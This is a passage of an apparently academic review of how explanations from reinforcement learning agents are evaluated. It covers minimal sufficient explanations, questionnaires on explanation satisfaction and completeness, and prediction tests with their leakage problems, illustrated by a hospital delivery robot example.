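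Before the idea was used in reinforcement learning, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) developed it in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* for planning agents, which work out their actions from a given model of the world instead of learning them by trial and error. One of their agents advised students on which courses to take, and another guided people with dementia through washing their hands, with explanations for their caregivers. An explanation consists of statements about how often the recommended action is likely to lead to a situation that brings a particular reward. The value of each statement is the expected number of visits to that situation multiplied by the reward. Khan and colleagues call a set of statements sufficient if it proves that the recommended action is the best available, and minimal if no smaller set would prove it.

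In practice, the sets were often small. Of 182 explanations for course advice, 134 needed one statement and 48 needed two, out of a possible four. The 382 explanations for handwashing needed between two and six, out of a possible 19. In the course advice, two-statement explanations tended to come from closer decisions. On average, another action was worth 81% as much as the best one in those decisions, compared with 46% for single-statement explanations. Users may therefore get longer explanations when the choice matters less.

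Khan and colleagues also set a stricter test of sufficiency. They assume that every statement they leave out has the lowest possible reward, and the recommendation must still beat the alternatives. Juozapaitis and colleagues drop this assumption because it makes explanations longer, and because the agent's preference is based on the values it actually predicted. This is reasonable, but the nurse then has to take part of the proof on trust. The explanation shows 10 units for the corridor and 6.5 against. Only someone who has seen the full list can confirm that the hidden drawbacks total less than the remaining 3.5.

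### Grouping reasons instead of dropping them

Another way to shorten an explanation is to merge its parts. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a method from information theory to decide how much to merge. They want to explain a reward function, which specifies how much reward each situation brings, by sorting the situations into groups. The method looks for the grouping that maximises

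I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

Here X is the full description of a situation, Y is its reward, and Z is the group it belongs to. The first term measures how many bits of information about the reward the groups preserve. The second, which the researchers call complexity, measures how many bits about the original situations the groups preserve. A larger β penalizes detail more, which leads to coarser groups.

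Suppose the explanation is a map of 25 squares, coloured by group. If every square has its own colour, the complexity is about 4.6 bits. If they all share one colour, the complexity is zero, but the map can't be used to tell good squares from bad. The researchers measure this loss as "distortion", the average squared error of the best possible guess at each square's reward from its colour.

They hypothesised that more distortion would reduce people's understanding and more complexity would increase their workload. In the first experiment, 51 people saw coloured maps of five-by-five grids with between one and eight regions. In one grid, the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other it was random. The researchers made some maps deliberately poor, for example by using vertical strips unrelated to the rewards, so that two maps could be equally complex but differ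 in distortion. Participants ranked features by importance, drew the path they thought would earn the most reward, and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. A second experiment, with 47 people, attached rewards to colours instead of places.

| Rewards | Ranking and distortion | Path and distortion | Workload and complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
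| Steady grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, continuous | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

These correlations were significant at p < 0.001 unless noted. The link between complexity and workload was significant in only one of the four cases taken separately, but it was significant in both experiments when Sanneman and colleagues combined the two kinds of reward and allowed for differences between individuals. The link between distortion and ranking is stronger, but part of it probably comes from the test itself, since someone who sees two squares in the same colour can't tell which is worth more.

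With this method, a designer can decide how much workload is acceptable, find the corresponding complexity, and choose the grouping with the least distortion at that level. But the participants were learning a reward function, not asking why a trained agent had made a choice. Grouping can also make the content less complete, because the method puts situations together if they have similar rewards, whatever the reason for those rewards. If a fall at the top step and a collision on the landing carried the same penalty, the robot's map would show both places in one colour. The nurse would know where the robot loses reward, but not that one place is dangerous for the robot and the other for people.

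### When the missing reason is the one the user needs

All these methods assess a reason by its role in the agent's behaviour or in the reward behind it. Khan and colleagues say that the minimal set is for users who want to understand the agent from as little information as necessary. This assumes that users don't need reasons that are unnecessary for the proof.

Suppose the nurse asks about the detour because the robot has been waking patients along the corridor. The minimal sufficient explanation covers delays, stairs and battery, and leaves out noise because at −0.5 it hardly affects the choice. The designers included noise but gave it little weight, and the nurse needs to know this. Otherwise, the nurse could easily conclude that they forgot about noise and ask them to add it. To change the robot's choice at this junction, the designers would have to make the noise penalty more than nine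 times as large, assuming everything else stayed the same.

An explanation can also omit a large reason. On a busier day, the expected delay on the landing might raise the advantage for on-time delivery from 6 to 7.5. Delivery alone would then outweigh the drawbacks of 7, so the explanation would leave out the stairs, even though their difference was still +4. Having heard only about delays, the nurse might ask visitors to keep the landing clear. If the robot could then meet its deadline by either route, the delivery advantage would fall to zero and the total for the corridor to −2. The robot would start driving past the top step, a risk the explanation had not mentioned. A sufficient explanation justifies the choice in the situation as it was, but users often want an explanation so that they can change the situation.

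The method from Sanneman and colleagues treats one reward function as the truth. They acknowledge that the method is not enough by itself when users prioritize different features.

The usual reply is that users can ask for more. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) argue that a system may hide explanations by default as long as people can call them up, and the interface built by Juozapaitis and colleagues offers the full set of differences alongside the selection. Some evidence suggests this can work. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations of the data behind an AI system. Participants who could open the details step by step took in significantly more than those who had only a summary, with a similar mental load. Those who saw all the details at once did not consistently critique what they had read better than the summary groups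 did.

But the option to ask for omitted reasons only helps people who use it. In the 2013 music study, participants seldom consulted the overview of the whole process, although half of those who did could describe the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. The way people can ask also affects whether they find out what is missing. A button that shows all reasons would reveal the noise penalty to anyone who pressed it, but if the robot only answers specific questions, the nurse has to think to ask about noise.

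A second reply is to choose reasons according to what the user already knows. The nurse surely knows that the corridor is longer, so the robot could leave out battery and mention noise instead. This explanation would cover only 10.5 of the 18 units of weight, down from 16.5, but it could well be more useful. However, the robot would need to know what the nurse knows. If it guesses wrong, it leaves out the strongest reason against its own choice, and the nurse may never notice.

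Knowing what people already know also doesn't reveal what they care about. The simplest way to find out is to ask the ward staff in advance which reasons they always want to see. If they name noise, the robot can add it to the minimal sufficient explanation, which then has four reasons and covers 17 of the 18 units. Leaving out the only remaining reason, the floor bonus, then has little benefit.

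## Asking users whether an explanation is complete and satisfying

Researchers usually ask users to rate an explanation, because counting its reasons doesn't show whether users think any are missing. Most studies of reinforcement learning agents take their questions from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) published in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system.

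### Eight statements and one average

The scale has eight statements, and users rate their agreement with each from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). The table shows shortened versions of the statements, with invented ratings that a nurse might give two explanations of the delivery robot's detour. Explanation A is "The robot avoided the stairs." Explanation B lists all five reward differences.

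| Statement | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I understand how the tool works | 5 | 3 |
| The explanation is satisfying | 4 | 3 |
| It has sufficient detail | 3 | 4 |
| It seems complete | 2 | 4 |
| It tells me how to use the tool | 4 | 3 |
| It is useful to my goals | 4 | 3 |
| It shows me how accurate the tool is | 3 | 4 |
| It lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

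The averages alone would show no difference between the two explanations, even though the nurse found A easier to understand and more useful but thought something was missing from it. Researchers interested in completeness therefore have to look at the fourth statement separately, as they generally do in studies of reinforcement learning. But Hoffman and colleagues tested the scale as a whole, so their results provide little evidence about that statement by itself.

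### Building and testing the scale

Hoffman and colleagues wrote nine statements based on qualities from the psychological literature on explanation, including understandability, sufficient detail, completeness and accuracy. They then asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, whether each statement was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary.

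Hoffman and colleagues summarised the raters' answers as a "content validity ratio" between −1 and +1. A value above zero means that more than half of the raters called a statement essential or useful. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with a doctorate. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the critical value but consider 0.43 to 0.60 reasonably high agreement. The raters did not include lay users, although later studies adopted the scale for them.

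The statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details" confused many raters, and the researchers dropped it. It was the only statement on which a good explanation should score low. Without it, the scale has no direct penalty for padding, and people who tend to agree with everything will give high ratings on every item.

To measure whether the statements belong together, the researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. It came to 0.86, which is good for a short questionnaire. They also report an average correlation of 0.71 between statements, but the two figures don't fit together. For k statements with similar spread and an average correlation of r,

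α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With eight statements, a correlation of 0.71 would give an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 implies a correlation of only about 0.43. Hoffman and colleagues also don't say whose ratings they used. If the ratings were the researchers' votes at the meeting, the figures don't measure how consistently users rate explanations.

Even if the alpha of 0.86 is right, it applies to all eight statements together. If they all measure the same thing about equally well, the reliability of a single statement is 0.43, as given by the formula, so more than half of the variation in its ratings would be noise. If the completeness statement measures something different from the others, alpha doesn't indicate how reliable its ratings are.

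The researchers also checked whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions, and the researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some factual errors. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at one of the researchers' institutes, gave the good versions an average total of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. Hoffman and colleagues call this difference marginally significant (p < 0.08), meaning it missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

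Two of the printed figures can't be right as they stand. One exceeds 40, the highest possible total for eight five-point ratings, so the volunteers may have used the version with nine statements. The other is the test statistic, F = 0.455, which is much too small for the stated p-value, although 4.55 would fit. The bad explanations were also worse in several ways at once, so the test can't show whether removing one reason from an otherwise good explanation would lower its completeness rating.

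Hoffman and colleagues published the scale with a very similar questionnaire, the Explanation Goodness Checklist. Its seven yes-or-no statements cover whether an explanation aids understanding, is satisfying, detailed, complete and actionable, and conveys how reliable and how trustworthy the tool is. Researchers or domain experts who did not build the system use the checklist to judge an explanation in advance, whereas users fill in the Satisfaction Scale after working with the system. The journal version of the paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), keeps this distinction.

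The distinction matters most for completeness. An independent researcher can check an explanation of the detour against the robot's five reward differences before ticking "yes", but the nurse has nothing to check it against.

### How studies of agents adapt it

Studies of reinforcement learning rarely use the scale in its original form. Madumal and colleagues kept half of its statements for their StarCraft study, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked for seven ratings in each of their two experiments. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) instead had users rate the seven statements of the Goodness Checklist on a five-point scale, rather than answer yes or no.

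| Study | What users rate | When they rate it | How the study analyses completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Madumal and colleagues | Understanding, satisfaction, sufficient detail, completeness | After each of five game videos | As a separate item |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | The same four, plus usefulness, accuracy and trust | Once, after the other tasks | As a separate item |
| Boggess and colleagues | Understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability, reliability, trust | After each set of questions | As a separate item |

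In all three studies, a claim about perceived completeness therefore depends on a single item. But Madumal and colleagues had each person answer it five times, which should reduce the noise somewhat.

### What users can know

A user who rates an explanation as complete is reporting that they didn't notice a gap. Their chance of noticing one depends on what they already know. Suppose two nurses hear that the robot avoided the stairs, an explanation that covers only one of its five reasons. One nurse often works near the landing and knows that visitors gather there, so she gives the explanation a 2 for completeness. The other is new to the ward and gives the same explanation a 4.

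Users may also give an explanation a low rating because it leaves them with a question unrelated to the agent's reasons. A nurse might want to know when the parcel will arrive, or why the hospital bought the robot. Adding reasons can also prompt new questions. Someone who learns that the robot loses reward for noise may then ask how much reward it loses.

The rating may also reflect a general liking for the explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses ratings of 30 scenarios, none of them about reinforcement learning. Scenarios that people rated highly for satisfaction tended to get high ratings for completeness and trust too. These explanations may have been better in every respect, or people may have formed one overall impression and applied it to every question.

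A high rating also doesn't show that the explanation was effective. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites an argument that subjective measures are poor predictors of how well explanations help people work with an AI. According to the same argument, researchers should measure how well the person and the AI perform together instead of testing users' mental models (their own pictures of how the AI works).

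### What the wording changes

The original statement is that the explanation "of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works seems complete". This fits a global explanation better than a local one. All five reward differences fully cover one turn into a corridor, but they leave most of how the robot works unexplained, so a careful participant could reasonably give them a low rating.

Boggess and colleagues added to their version that explanations are sufficiently complete if they provide "all the needed information to answer the questions", meaning the multiple-choice questions about the robots that participants had just worked through. Users can judge this much better, because they know whether they had to guess. But under this definition, completeness depends on which questions were asked. If every question about the delivery robot concerned the stairs, users would be right to give a 5 to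 an explanation that mentioned only the stairs.

The two wordings could therefore rank the same explanations differently, and none of the three studies tested whether they do. An average of 3.8 in one study is comparable with 3.8 in another only if both used the same question.

A better question might also let users report that an explanation is too detailed or too complex. The statement about sufficient detail in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale doesn't let them report an excess. In the analysis of 30 scenarios, the complexity scale ran from −2 ("too simple") to +2 ("too complex"), with the ideal at zero, and the most satisfying scenarios clustered near the middle.

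### Rating an explanation that isn't there

Madumal and colleagues compared their causal explanations with explanations that only named relevant variables, and with game videos shown without any explanation. The group that saw only the videos also filled in the satisfaction scale, although it had no explanation to rate.

People who received no explanation rated its completeness about 0.17 points higher than people who had received the relevant variables, judging by the differences Madumal and colleagues report between groups. They were also slightly more positive on the other three statements. These differences are small and the paper doesn't test them, so they may be due to chance. Still, it is unclear what people without an explanation were rating. Some may have taken the written description of the scene that came with each video for the explanation. Others may have rated how well they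 had followed the game.

The study by Alabdulkarim and colleagues seems to have the same problem. Its statistics for the satisfaction survey cover every group, including one that saw only the correct answer to each prediction task. A group without explanations is a sensible baseline for a test of understanding, because its members can still try to predict what an agent will do. For completeness ratings, a group given a shorter explanation is a better comparison.

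### Seven chances to find a difference

When researchers test seven ratings separately at the usual 5% level, they are likely to find some differences by luck. If the explanations were equally good and the ratings independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. It is lower in practice because the ratings tend to move together, but it can still be well above 5%.

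In one comparison by Boggess and colleagues, participants gave seven ratings to each of two summaries of the robots' behaviour, a chart and an animation. Only the completeness ratings differed significantly (p ≤ 0.02), in favour of the chart. This result would not pass a strict correction for seven comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. Boggess and colleagues mention no correction, and they had predicted higher ratings in general, not for completeness in particular. The chart may well have seemed more complete, but the result needs a second study before anyone relies on it.

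Alabdulkarim and colleagues used Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing several groups but not for repeating the analysis on seven ratings. The simplest solution is to name completeness as the main rating before collecting data, so that its test needs no correction for the other six.

### The System Causability Scale

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) presents an alternative developed for medicine, the System Causability Scale, which is modelled on a popular ten-item questionnaire about the usability of computer systems. The paper uses "causability" to mean how well an explanation gives a user causal understanding. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1.

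As an illustration, a doctor used the scale to rate the Framingham Risk Tool, which uses factors such as age, smoking and cholesterol to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease.

| Statement, shortened | Doctor's rating |
| --- | --- |
| The data included all relevant known causal factors, in enough detail | 3 |
| I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
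| I could change the level of detail on demand | 5 |
| I did not need support to understand them | 5 |
| They helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| I could use them with my own knowledge | 3 |
| I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 |
| Most people would learn to understand them very quickly | 3 |
| I did not need more references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| I received them in a timely and efficient manner | 5 |
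| Total | 43 of 50 (0.86) |

The doctor gave a high total score but was neutral on the first statement, which is the closest to measuring completeness. The overall score hid this doubt about missing factors.

The first statement concerns the data, not the explanation, though it reads like a direct question about missing reasons. A doctor can compare the tool's inputs with what is known about heart disease to check whether the tool considers everything it should. Content completeness is whether the explanation reports everything the tool did consider. If the delivery robot had no noise penalty, an explanation could list all the robot's actual reasons and still get a low rating from a nurse who thinks the robot should take noise into account.

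There is little evidence that the System Causability Scale works. In the original paper, only one doctor tried it, and Holzinger and colleagues wrote that they were still working on an evaluation study. They also warned that the distance from "disagree" to "neutral" may differ from the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree". This makes averages of such ratings questionable, including those from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) describes the System Causability Scale as designed for brevity rather than absolute validity.

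A later translation exposed problems with some of the wording. For *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), experts rated each statement, and the researchers dropped the one about whether most people would learn quickly. The statement about causal factors got the highest possible score for necessity, but only 0.62 on a second index, just above the cut-off of 0.6. The researchers kept it and made its wording simpler and clearer. So the experts agreed that users should be asked about missing factors, but were less satisfied with the wording of the question.

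### Whether a reason justifies the action

Other researchers have asked users whether an explanation adequately justifies an action, without mentioning completeness. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to explain moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The network learned from over 2,000 moves that human players had explained aloud.

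In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five moves. For each move they read a rationale from the network, one picked at random from the players' explanations, and one that three researchers had chosen as best. They rated every rationale on four statements: it made them confident in the character's ability, it looked as if a human had made it, it adequately justified the action, and it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

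Ehsan and colleagues arrived at these statements through a literature review, preliminary tests, and interviews with experts and participants. The statement about justification comes from a measure of "output quality" in a model of how people come to accept new technology. The ratings did distinguish the network's rationales from random ones, which scored much lower on all four statements. That was an easy test, though, because a random rationale often described something that wasn't happening in the game. They report no separate test of whether the statement about justification measures what it should.

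An adequate justification can be far from complete. The nurse might consider the risk at the stairs enough to justify the detour, even though four other reasons also played a part. The justification doesn't have to be true either. The false story about the cleaner would also justify the detour. In Ehsan and colleagues' study, human players made the frog's moves, so there were no agent's reasons to check the rationales against.

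Participants also had to explain their ratings in writing. Ehsan and colleagues found from these comments that people judged justification mainly by whether the rationale fitted the situation and showed awareness of the surroundings. When rating the statement about understanding, some compared the rationale with what they would have said. One wrote: "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" People who judge explanations this way will approve of familiar reasons, whether or not those reasons produced the agent's action.

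Ratings in the study also seemed to depend on what else people saw. The best human rationales received lower ratings when they appeared beside the network's more detailed ones. In the second study, 65 other people compared the network's short and detailed rationales, and all of them named the level of detail and clarity as a difference. People may notice an omission much more easily when a fuller explanation is next to it. But in everyday use the nurse would see only one explanation, so a side-by-side rating could overstate how easily users notice gaps.

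### Checking ratings against comments

A rating of 2 for completeness shows only that a user felt something was missing. Written comments can show what it was. Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked participants to write about the explanations, and three of the researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. One category in the first experiment, "Need More Information", was for comments in which participants said why an explanation was lacking and what they wanted to know.

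Among the three groups that received an explanation, such comments made up 35% of the relevant comments from people who saw average Q-values, 27% from those who saw a coloured map of values, and 21% from those who read explanations written by the researchers. Only 42% of responses included comments on the explanation's content that could be categorised this way, so the researchers considered the numbers too small for a statistical test. Their initial agreement on these categories was 76%.

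In their second experiment, which used a more complex game, Alabdulkarim and colleagues recorded what people thought was missing from the explanations, with 83.5% agreement. Participants asked about the game's rules, its world, and the agent's goals and strategies. One person who had answered every question correctly still wrote that the agent's motivation "doesn't make sense to me". They say their explanations already contained all the information they could extract about the sources of reward, so some of what users wanted was outside the list of reasons.

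Researchers can interpret completeness ratings by comparing each user's request for more information with the designers' list of reasons. If a nurse who has heard only about the stairs asks whether people on the landing made a difference, the low rating reflects a real omission. If the nurse asks about battery use after reading an explanation that mentions it, the nurse missed that reason or didn't understand it. A question about whether the robot can use the lift may point to a reason the designers forgot to list, or the nurse may just be curious.

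A specific request for more information is good evidence that the user noticed a gap in the explanation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they didn't, because people often leave comment boxes empty or write a few words to get through the survey.

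## Testing whether users understood the reasons

Asking users to predict what the agent will do may reveal that they are missing a reason, even if they left the comment box empty. Suppose a researcher asks the nurse which way the robot goes when nobody is on the landing. A nurse who has heard only about the stairs will probably say the corridor. But the robot takes the short way, because without delays on the landing, the corridor is no longer better for delivering on time.

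Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do with them. They say that ratings of confidence or understanding record opinions and can't show whether an explanation serves its purpose. They add that ratings may depend on who takes part and how a question is phrased, and that researchers often adopt Hoffman and colleagues' recommendations without a grounding in survey design. They want researchers to also measure "actionability", which they define as the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour.

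Tests share some of these weaknesses, since a badly worded question can confuse people whether it asks for a rating or a prediction. But a prediction usually has a right answer, which the researcher can find by running the agent.

Gyevnar and Towers accept that nobody will use an explanation they dislike, and argue that ratings and tests complement each other. Ratings show what users prefer and may be willing to adopt, while tests show what they can do. Researchers who collect both can also check whether the confident users are the ones who are right. This matters because users with strong but false beliefs about an agent may be worse off than users who received no explanation.

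### Five tests and their flaws

Gyevnar and Towers describe five measures for people who want to check an agent's behaviour or investigate a mistake. They also suggest measures for people who work alongside an agent, such as how much the team gets done and how often its members get in each other's way. But a team can do well without any explanation, so a good team score doesn't show that the human knows the agent's reasons.

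The usual test in this field asks users to predict the agent's next action. They see a situation and an explanation and pick the action from a list, and their score is the share of correct answers. The test is easy to run and check, but the answers may be easy to guess. It is also hard to set up for agents with very many possible actions, and one action gives little information about a task that takes hundreds. The test also needs situations where one action is clearly the best choice for the agent. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) had participants study examples of an agent's behaviour and predict its actions in other situations. In one environment, the study left out situations with several equally good actions, because a sensible answer could have counted as wrong.

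To test whether users can identify the goal, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions. Users see an explanation of one agent's behaviour and choose its goal from a list. The score is again the share of correct answers, which researchers can compare with guessing. This test takes more work, because every goal needs its own reward function and trained agent. A correct answer can also be too general. For example, a nurse might correctly pick "deliver parcels on time without accidents" without knowing that noise affects the agent's behaviour at all.

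A sub-goal is what the agent is trying to achieve over its next few actions, such as reaching the far end of the corridor. Users pick the sub-goal from a list, and explanations can mention both the next action and the final goal without revealing the answer. The main flaw is that scoring requires knowing the agent's true sub-goal, and Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine it. Researchers may therefore have to label the situations by hand. Users then score well if they agree with the researchers, who may be wrong about what the agent was trying to do.

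Another test is to ask users what would have to change for the agent to act differently. They choose from a set of altered situations or edit the situation themselves, and the researcher runs the agent to see whether its action changes. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a version in which users change an attribute to get a different prediction from an AI. Finding the smallest change that works can take a lot of computing. The test is also a poor fit for explanations that already give the answer, such as one telling the nurse that the robot would have come past the stairs if the landing had been empty.

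The last measure is how long users take to answer, which roughly indicates mental effort. It is easy to record but very noisy. Users may answer quickly because the explanation was clear or because they didn't read it, so time is only informative alongside accuracy.

### Making a minor reason decisive

Next-action prediction is the easiest of these tests to pass with an incomplete explanation. A nurse who knows only that people on the landing delay the robot will always predict correctly that it takes the corridor on an ordinary afternoon. To find out whether the nurse also knows about noise, the researcher needs a situation in which noise changes the robot's choice.

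Suppose the robot's penalty for noise grows with the number of patients asleep along the corridor. During the afternoon rest hour, when visitors wait on the landing, only this figure changes:

| Reward type | Ordinary afternoon | Rest hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-time delivery | +6 | +6 |
| Stairs avoided | +4 | +4 |
| Floor bonus | +1 | +1 |
| Battery | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| Noise | −0.5 | −5 |
| **Total for the corridor** | **+4** | **−0.5** |
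| **Route** | Corridor | Short way |

A nurse who doesn't know that noise affects the robot's choice has no reason to expect it to take the short way. Asking which change would alter the robot's choice could reveal the same gap, but only if the question is specifically about noise. Otherwise, a nurse who doesn't know about noise could still correctly answer that an empty landing would alter the choice.

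The question should say only that the patients are asleep, because mentioning a higher noise penalty would tell the nurse that noise is one of the robot's reasons. A nurse who knows that noise counts but not by how much still can't work out the answer, so the full explanation has to include how the penalty grows. The researcher also needs cases in which some patients are asleep and the robot still takes the corridor, as it would with noise at −2, where the total is +2.5. Otherwise the nurse could do well by answering "short way" whenever anyone is asleep. Since there are only two routes, a single correct answer could easily be luck.

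A more direct approach is to ask users which reasons the agent has and how they rank. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose two tests of this kind. In one, users describe in their own words how the agent makes decisions. In the other, they pick the agent's reasons from a list that includes false ones and give each a weight. Both tests have the same score:

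score = items in both the user's answer and the agent's list ÷ items in either

An item is either a reason or a comparison between two reasons, such as "battery matters more than the stairs". Ranked by size, the robot's five reward differences give five reasons and ten comparisons, or 15 items. The nurse's score could then come out as follows:

| The nurse's answer | Items in both | Items in either | Score |
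| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery, then stairs | 3 | 15 | 0.20 |
| Four reasons in the right order, without noise | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
| All five in the right order | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| All five in the right order, then a weak radio signal | 15 | 21 | 0.71 |

A nurse who leaves out noise loses a third of the score, although noise accounts for only 3% of the total weight. The score therefore detects a missing minor reason well, but it is too harsh as a measure of how much of the robot's preference the nurse can explain.

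A list can also suggest answers to people. A nurse who has never thought about noise may tick it because it sounds plausible. Someone who writes freely gets no such hint, but may leave out a reason they know because it seems too obvious. It therefore makes sense to ask for the free answer first and then show the list.

Sanneman and Shah's other two tests are about behaviour. Users choose the best of several routes, or produce the route they think would earn the agent the most reward. The second test is scored by comparing rewards:

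score = 1 − (reward of the best route − reward of the user's route) ÷ reward of the best route

On an ordinary afternoon, any nurse who draws the corridor gets a perfect 1, so this test needs situations like the rest hour too.

A later study, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), ran a suite of such tests on people. When a reward had more features, participants understood it less well and found it more work. Showing participants the reward information directly was effective at every level of complexity, but their workload was higher when they saw all or nearly all of it.

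The researcher also has to know the correct ranking, which can be hard to determine. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out the priorities of agents that played Pacman. A normal pill was worth 1 point and a ghost at least 20, but an agent trained on these rewards concentrated on the pills because the maze contained so many. The researchers had to study each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games to determine its priorities.

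Participants can rank an agent's preferences correctly without knowing all the reasons for its actions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), participants ranked the preferences of agents that drove a car on a motorway. The agents earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. The explanation had a component for each of these rewards but none for the penalty for crashing, so a participant could have ranked all three rewards correctly without knowing that the agents were also penalised for crashing.

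### When the explanation contains the answer

If a nurse reads "The robot prefers the corridor" and is then asked to predict the robot's route, the nurse will predict it correctly even though the explanation contains no reason. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make an explanation look much more effective than it is.

In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), participants predicted how AI models would classify film reviews and records of people's incomes. They first studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. To keep the explanations from giving away the answers, Hase and Bansal provided them only for the examples, not for the new cases. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, although studying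 the examples a second time could have helped by itself.

To control for guessing, they also used test cases in which the model was right half the time, so participants who simply gave the true answer would have scored only 50%. For the delivery robot, this would mean including junctions where it does something a sensible person wouldn't expect.

Hase and Bansal also ran a second test in which participants saw a case and its explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case. This task resembles the rest-hour question. The output stayed the same in half of the altered cases, so participants couldn't assume that every change affected it.

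Another approach is to adjust the score afterwards. For *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), researchers checked whether a program could predict a model's output from the explanation alone. They sorted the explanations into those that leaked the output and those that didn't, measured how much each group improved predictions, and averaged the two results. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and improve accuracy by 40 percentage points, while the other ten improve it by 2. The plain average is 36.2 points, and the adjusted one is

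(40 + 2) ÷ 2 = 21

Almost all of the adjusted score still comes from explanations that give the answer away. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) similarly objects that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem. It also describes a setup that withholds explanations during the test.

Leakage remains a problem in recent work. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which language models replace human participants. Researchers had swapped meaningful answers such as "surgeon" for neutral labels to stop the models from solving the task on their own. Poché and colleagues then added an "explanation" that merely named the class behind each label. This empty explanation scored higher than every genuine method they compared it with. They recommend including one in such experiments to show how high a score leakage alone can produce.

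Removing the answer from the explanation would also prevent leakage, but it could make the explanation unnatural. Gyevnar and Towers point out that next-action tests rule out explanations that name the next action, even though some explanations need to name it. For example, it is hard to explain why the robot took the corridor without mentioning the corridor. To test the complete explanation, a researcher should leave it intact and ask about a different situation.

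### Guessing Ms. Pacman's goal

In October 2025, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put the goal test into practice. They used Ms. Pacman, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating an energy pill, the player can eat the ghosts too. The researchers trained four agents:

| Goal | Reward |
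| --- | --- |
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

They included the last agent to see whether people could recognise behaviour that seems irrational.

The 100 participants came from the recruitment website Prolific. All lived in North America or the UK, spoke English as their first language and had finished secondary school. Each person saw four kinds of explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had, four times with each kind. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%. Participants rated their confidence after every answer. After each set of four, they rated how easy the goal had been to identify and how well the explanation had helped them understand it.

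| What participants saw | Correct goals | Ease (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| A description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| A saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Only the video worked for every goal, though people still confused goals with similar strategies. They recognised the agent that ate pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5%. Of the 100 participants, 44 answered at least three of the four video questions correctly. At most nine did so with any other explanation.

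Much of the score for the chart of expected rewards came from one goal. Participants were right 50.5% of the time about the agent whose goal was to lose a life, but averaged only about 30% on the other three. Towers and colleagues point out that this was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. This partial leakage would have been hard to spot from the overall score.

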